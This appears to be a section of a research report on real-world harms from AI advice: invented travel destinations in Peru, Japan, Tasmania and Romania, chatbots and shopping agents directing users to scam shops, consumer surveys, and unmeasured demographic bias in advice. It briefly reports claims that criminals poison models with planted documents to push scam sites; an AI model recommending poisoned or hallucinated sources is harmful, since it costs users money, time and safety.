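### Journeys to places that do not exist

The clearest cases come from travel, because people who set out for an invented place discover on arrival that it doesn't exist. *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026) recounts a case from Tasmania and two others, from Peru and Japan, that the BBC reported in 2025. *Sute de oameni au ajuns în Jurilovca pentru un festival* (Tescan, 2026) reports a fourth case, in which more than ten coaches of tourists arrived in Jurilovca, Romania, for a festival one weekend in September 2026.

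| Place | The false information | What the travelers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Andes, Peru | A "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" that does not exist | About €140 |
| A mountain in Japan | The wrong operating hours for a real ropeway | Their way down before dark |
| Weldborough, Tasmania | Hot springs that do not exist | Time, including a detour by a group of 24 |
| Jurilovca, Romania | A festival that nobody held that year | Time and the cost of the trip |

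A local tour guide reported the Peruvian case to the BBC after overhearing two tourists talking about the canyon and stopping them from going on. The guide said they had paid the €140 to reach a remote rural road, with no guide and no real destination. They could have come to much greater harm if they had gone looking for the canyon alone.

Two travelers in Japan used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike on a real mountain, but it gave them the wrong closing time for the ropeway. They learned at the top that the ropeway had stopped running. Most tests would count a wrong closing time as a minor error, but it left the travelers on the mountain at night.

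The tourists in Tasmania could be misled without using a chatbot because the false recommendation appeared in a tour company's blog post. *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, 2026) reports that the company had outsourced its marketing to a contractor, which used AI. The post recommended the springs as a "tranquil haven". The company's owner normally checked each post, but this one went online while he was abroad. Kristy Probert, who owns the hotel in Weldborough, said she was getting about five phone calls a day about the springs, and at least two or three visitors. Her account is good evidence that people made the journey. Neither article quotes any of the visitors, so the extent of the harm to them is unknown.

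Similarly, in May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list on which 10 of the 15 titles did not exist. A freelance writer had compiled the list with AI and not checked it. This case reaches the second step because the newspaper put the list in front of its readers. Anyone who tried to buy one of the ten books would have lost some time, but not the price of the book, because no shop could sell it. For this reason, most invented items cause only small losses. Users lose more when they have to travel to the item, or when a criminal offers to sell it.

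The evidence that ChatGPT misled users is weakest in the case of Jurilovca, where tourists arrived for a festival of Lipovan borscht, a local soup, that the village had held in earlier years but not in 2026. The mayor said that ChatGPT, when asked, gave the "hallucinated" answer that the festival was on that weekend. This shows that ChatGPT could give the wrong answer, but not that the tourists had asked it. Antena 3 CNN's *Sute de turiști s-au dus în weekend la un festival* (2026) reports that the false news first appeared on social media and that ChatGPT confirmed it afterward. Brumă's *Peste 10 autocare pline turiști au ajuns la un festival* (2026) reports that the mayor also blamed travel agencies, and people who came by coach may have trusted the agency that sold them the seat. If ChatGPT was repeating a false post found through a search, the error came from the post.

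The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, classifies the case as economic harm. It puts the number of tourists in the thousands, while the Romanian reports put it in the hundreds. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, which the OECD does not present as its official view.

Four cases are too few to show how common such losses are. Anne Hardy, a tourism researcher whom Ralphs interviewed, said that about 37% of tourists use AI for travel advice, and that research suggests 90% of AI-generated itineraries contain mistakes. If both figures are roughly right, either most of the mistakes do travelers little harm or nearly all of the losses go unreported in the news.

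### Fake shops

A user who buys from a fraudulent shop can lose the full price of the goods and may also have their card details stolen. Recommending such a shop is a failure to vet sources rather than a hallucination.

In November 2026 the company Podqi published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) summarizes the results, which The Verge had reported. Podqi asked the chatbots about about 151 brands, including where to buy them, whether they ship internationally and what their regional websites are. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports a total of 6,795 answers. Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a real retailer, posed as one that had closed, or sold knockoffs.

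Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included one, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the user about it. ChatGPT warned users most often, in 24% of its answers that included a risky site. If each chatbot gave the same number of answers, about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site, and Perplexity and Gemini together warned users in about 3% of their answers that included one.

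These rates depend on the questions asked. Questions about smaller brands and regional websites produced risky answers more often. Asking about a brand's regional website presumes that it has one, which may encourage a wrong answer, as in Jung and Gonen's tests. Someone who asks which laptop to buy may therefore see fewer risky sites. A buyer of knockoffs also receives a product, unlike the customer of a shop that ships nothing. Podqi has a commercial interest in the problem, and its test covers only the first step because it involved no shoppers.

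TechSpot's *PSA* reports that Ask Silver, a company that runs a free scam checker, found ChatGPT linking to clones of two British retailers' websites, those of the home furnishings chain Dunelm and the shoe and bag seller Russell & Bromley. The clones offered discounts of up to 80%, took orders and delivered nothing. Russell & Bromley had gone into administration in January 2026 and become part of the retailer Next, so it no longer had its own official website to compete with the clones. Ask Silver has a commercial interest, since its product is for people who worry about scams.

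*‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, a press release from the British consumer protection body National Trading Standards, reports, based on Ask Silver's data, that the clones receive hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations. If this is correct, many people have followed the links, which is part of the third step. But the release does not say how Ask Silver counted these visitors or how many of them paid, and it does not identify any victims or give any amounts lost.

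Both organizations suggest that criminals are "poisoning" the models by planting documents in their training data. The press release cites research showing that a small number of malicious documents can be enough. These cases could also have happened without poisoning, because a chatbot that searches the web can find a cloned site just as a person can, especially when the real shop has closed its own.

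In Tom's Guide's *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT*, Amanda Caswell, the publication's AI editor, describes ordering a swimsuit and a pair of shorts from a website that ChatGPT had recommended. It looked like the official site of a popular swimwear brand, and the prices were 50% off, which she found good but not suspicious. Nothing arrived, and the real company told her that it had never received her order. She doesn't mention whether her card issuer refunded the $150.

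Caswell calls this largely a problem with the web rather than with AI, and she might have found the same shop through an ordinary search. However, she checked less because she had taken the chatbot's recommendation as a sign that the shop was legitimate. OpenAI replied that it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in ChatGPT's shopping results and had taken action against those it had identified.

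A user who has an AI agent do the buying may never see the suggestion, whereas someone in Caswell's position would have had a chance to notice a strange web address before paying. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test of nine models over 6,156 shopping runs. Overall, the models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, and only Claude Opus never did. No customer lost money in this test, and nobody has counted the programmers who installed malware under a package name that a model invented.

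### What shoppers say about following AI advice

Users reject many suggestions before those suggestions can cause any loss. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports that consumers turn down about six in ten of the products that AI shopping assistants suggest. They may reject a product because it is wrong for them or costs too much, so this figure does not show that they would spot a false description or a fake shop.

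Surveys give conflicting results on how carefully people check AI recommendations. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Rithum research* describes a survey of 1,046 online shoppers in the US and UK, in which 64% of those aged 18 to 27 had bought something based on an AI recommendation without verifying it elsewhere. In ConsumerAffairs' *How much do you trust AI to recommend product purchases?*, 98% of respondents said they verify a brand through other sources before deciding. The surveys asked different questions, and a person who usually checks may still have skipped it once. But the first survey also found that 95% of shoppers don't check a model's information against the brand's website, which is hard to reconcile with the second survey's 98% unless people rely on reviews and search results instead. People may also overstate how carefully they check.

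*How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a European experiment that showed consumers incorrect advice from a shopping assistant. They felt much more strongly that the service had failed to meet their expectations, and the results suggest that their trust in the assistant may determine whether they still buy the product. This applies only to errors that shoppers notice, because an unnoticed error gives them no reason to lose trust.

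In a September 2026 survey by SmartCustomer, some shoppers regretted following AI advice (Walk-Morris, 2026, *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations*). Most respondents held AI companies at least partly responsible for the integrity of the sources behind their recommendations.

Chain Store Age's *Consumer comfort, interest in AI shopping assistants grows* reports on another survey, by the coupon company CouponFollow, of more than 1,000 US consumers. In that survey, 14% had regretted or returned a purchase based on an AI recommendation, and a quarter had spent more than they planned because of such recommendations. Only 69% had ever used an AI shopping assistant, so if the 14% is a share of everyone surveyed, it amounts to about 20% of those users.

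Regret is a poor measure of harm from bad advice. People also regret and return things they chose without AI, and the survey has no comparable figure for those purchases. Someone may return a shirt because it doesn't suit them, even though the chatbot described it accurately. And a shopper who paid too much because the chatbot left out a cheaper shop won't report regret if they never learn about that shop.

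Satisfaction figures have the same weakness. E-Commerce Times reports a survey of 1,000 consumers for Akeneo, which sells software for managing product information. About three-quarters of them had noticed AI recommendations or chatbots, and 32% of that group had bought something on an AI recommendation. Of those buyers, who numbered about 240, 84% described the experience as positive. Like CouponFollow's result, this suggests that most purchases made on AI advice turn out acceptably.

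### Whether unequal advice has left anyone worse off

Studies of demographic bias have measured only the model's output. Born and colleagues used imaginary job seekers in their experiments, Samad and colleagues used imaginary home buyers, and Choukhmane and colleagues only simulated the steps after the model's output. No published experiment or field study appears to have tracked how unequal chatbot advice affected the pay real users accepted, the homes they bought or the money they earned.

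There also appears to be no ruling that a chatbot gave a user worse recommendations because of the user's race or gender. In a housing case, the user might not have to prove a financial loss if courts apply the ban on racial steering to chatbots.

The closest thing to evidence from users is a survey by Talkdesk, which sells customer service software. After the 2025 holiday season, 24% of shoppers surveyed said that an AI chatbot had given them a product recommendation they considered biased, often because of stereotypes. This suggests that some users notice stereotyped suggestions, but the survey did not measure whether they bought the product or lost anything. Some respondents may also have meant bias toward a brand. In CouponFollow's survey, 61% thought that AI favors certain brands or products.

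It is hard for users to tell whether they have been harmed, because each of them sees only one answer and has nothing to compare it with. The tourists in Weldborough knew that something was wrong when they found no hot springs. But a woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request, and then gets that salary, may be pleased with the advice even if the same model would have told a man with her experience to ask for $5,000 more. She could notice a crude stereotype in the wording, but not that an option had been left out or that the suggested salary was lower than a man's.

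A woman who compared a model's salary advice to her with its advice to a male colleague would learn only a little about whether her gender affected it. Their jobs and questions would differ, and the model might give either of them a different figure if asked again. Her pay also depends on the employer's budget, the other candidates and how well she negotiates, so even a complete record of her chat would not show how much the advice cost her.

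Researchers can study these harms by comparing many users, but usually no single organization has the necessary records. The chatbot company has records of the advice, while the employer or bank has records of what happened next. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues could measure unequal treatment by human advisers because they had records of real meetings with clients.

An experiment could avoid the need for such records. Researchers could recruit women who are about to negotiate a job offer and randomly divide them into two groups. One group would use an ordinary chatbot that knows their gender, and the other would use the same chatbot with all signs of gender removed. The difference in the salaries they accept would measure the harm, without anyone having to receive deliberately worse advice. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed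 in each group is about

n = 15.7 × (standard deviation of accepted salaries ÷ difference in average accepted salary)²

Suppose accepted salaries have a standard deviation of $15,000 and removing gender raises the average salary target by $5,820, the average gap that Born and colleagues found between men and women. If each extra dollar in the target adds 50 cents to the salary a woman accepts, the difference is $2,910 and the experiment needs about 420 women in each group. If it adds only 10 cents, the difference is $582 and each group needs about 10,400. Losing $582 a year would matter to the women affected, but a study of a few hundred people would probably not detect it.
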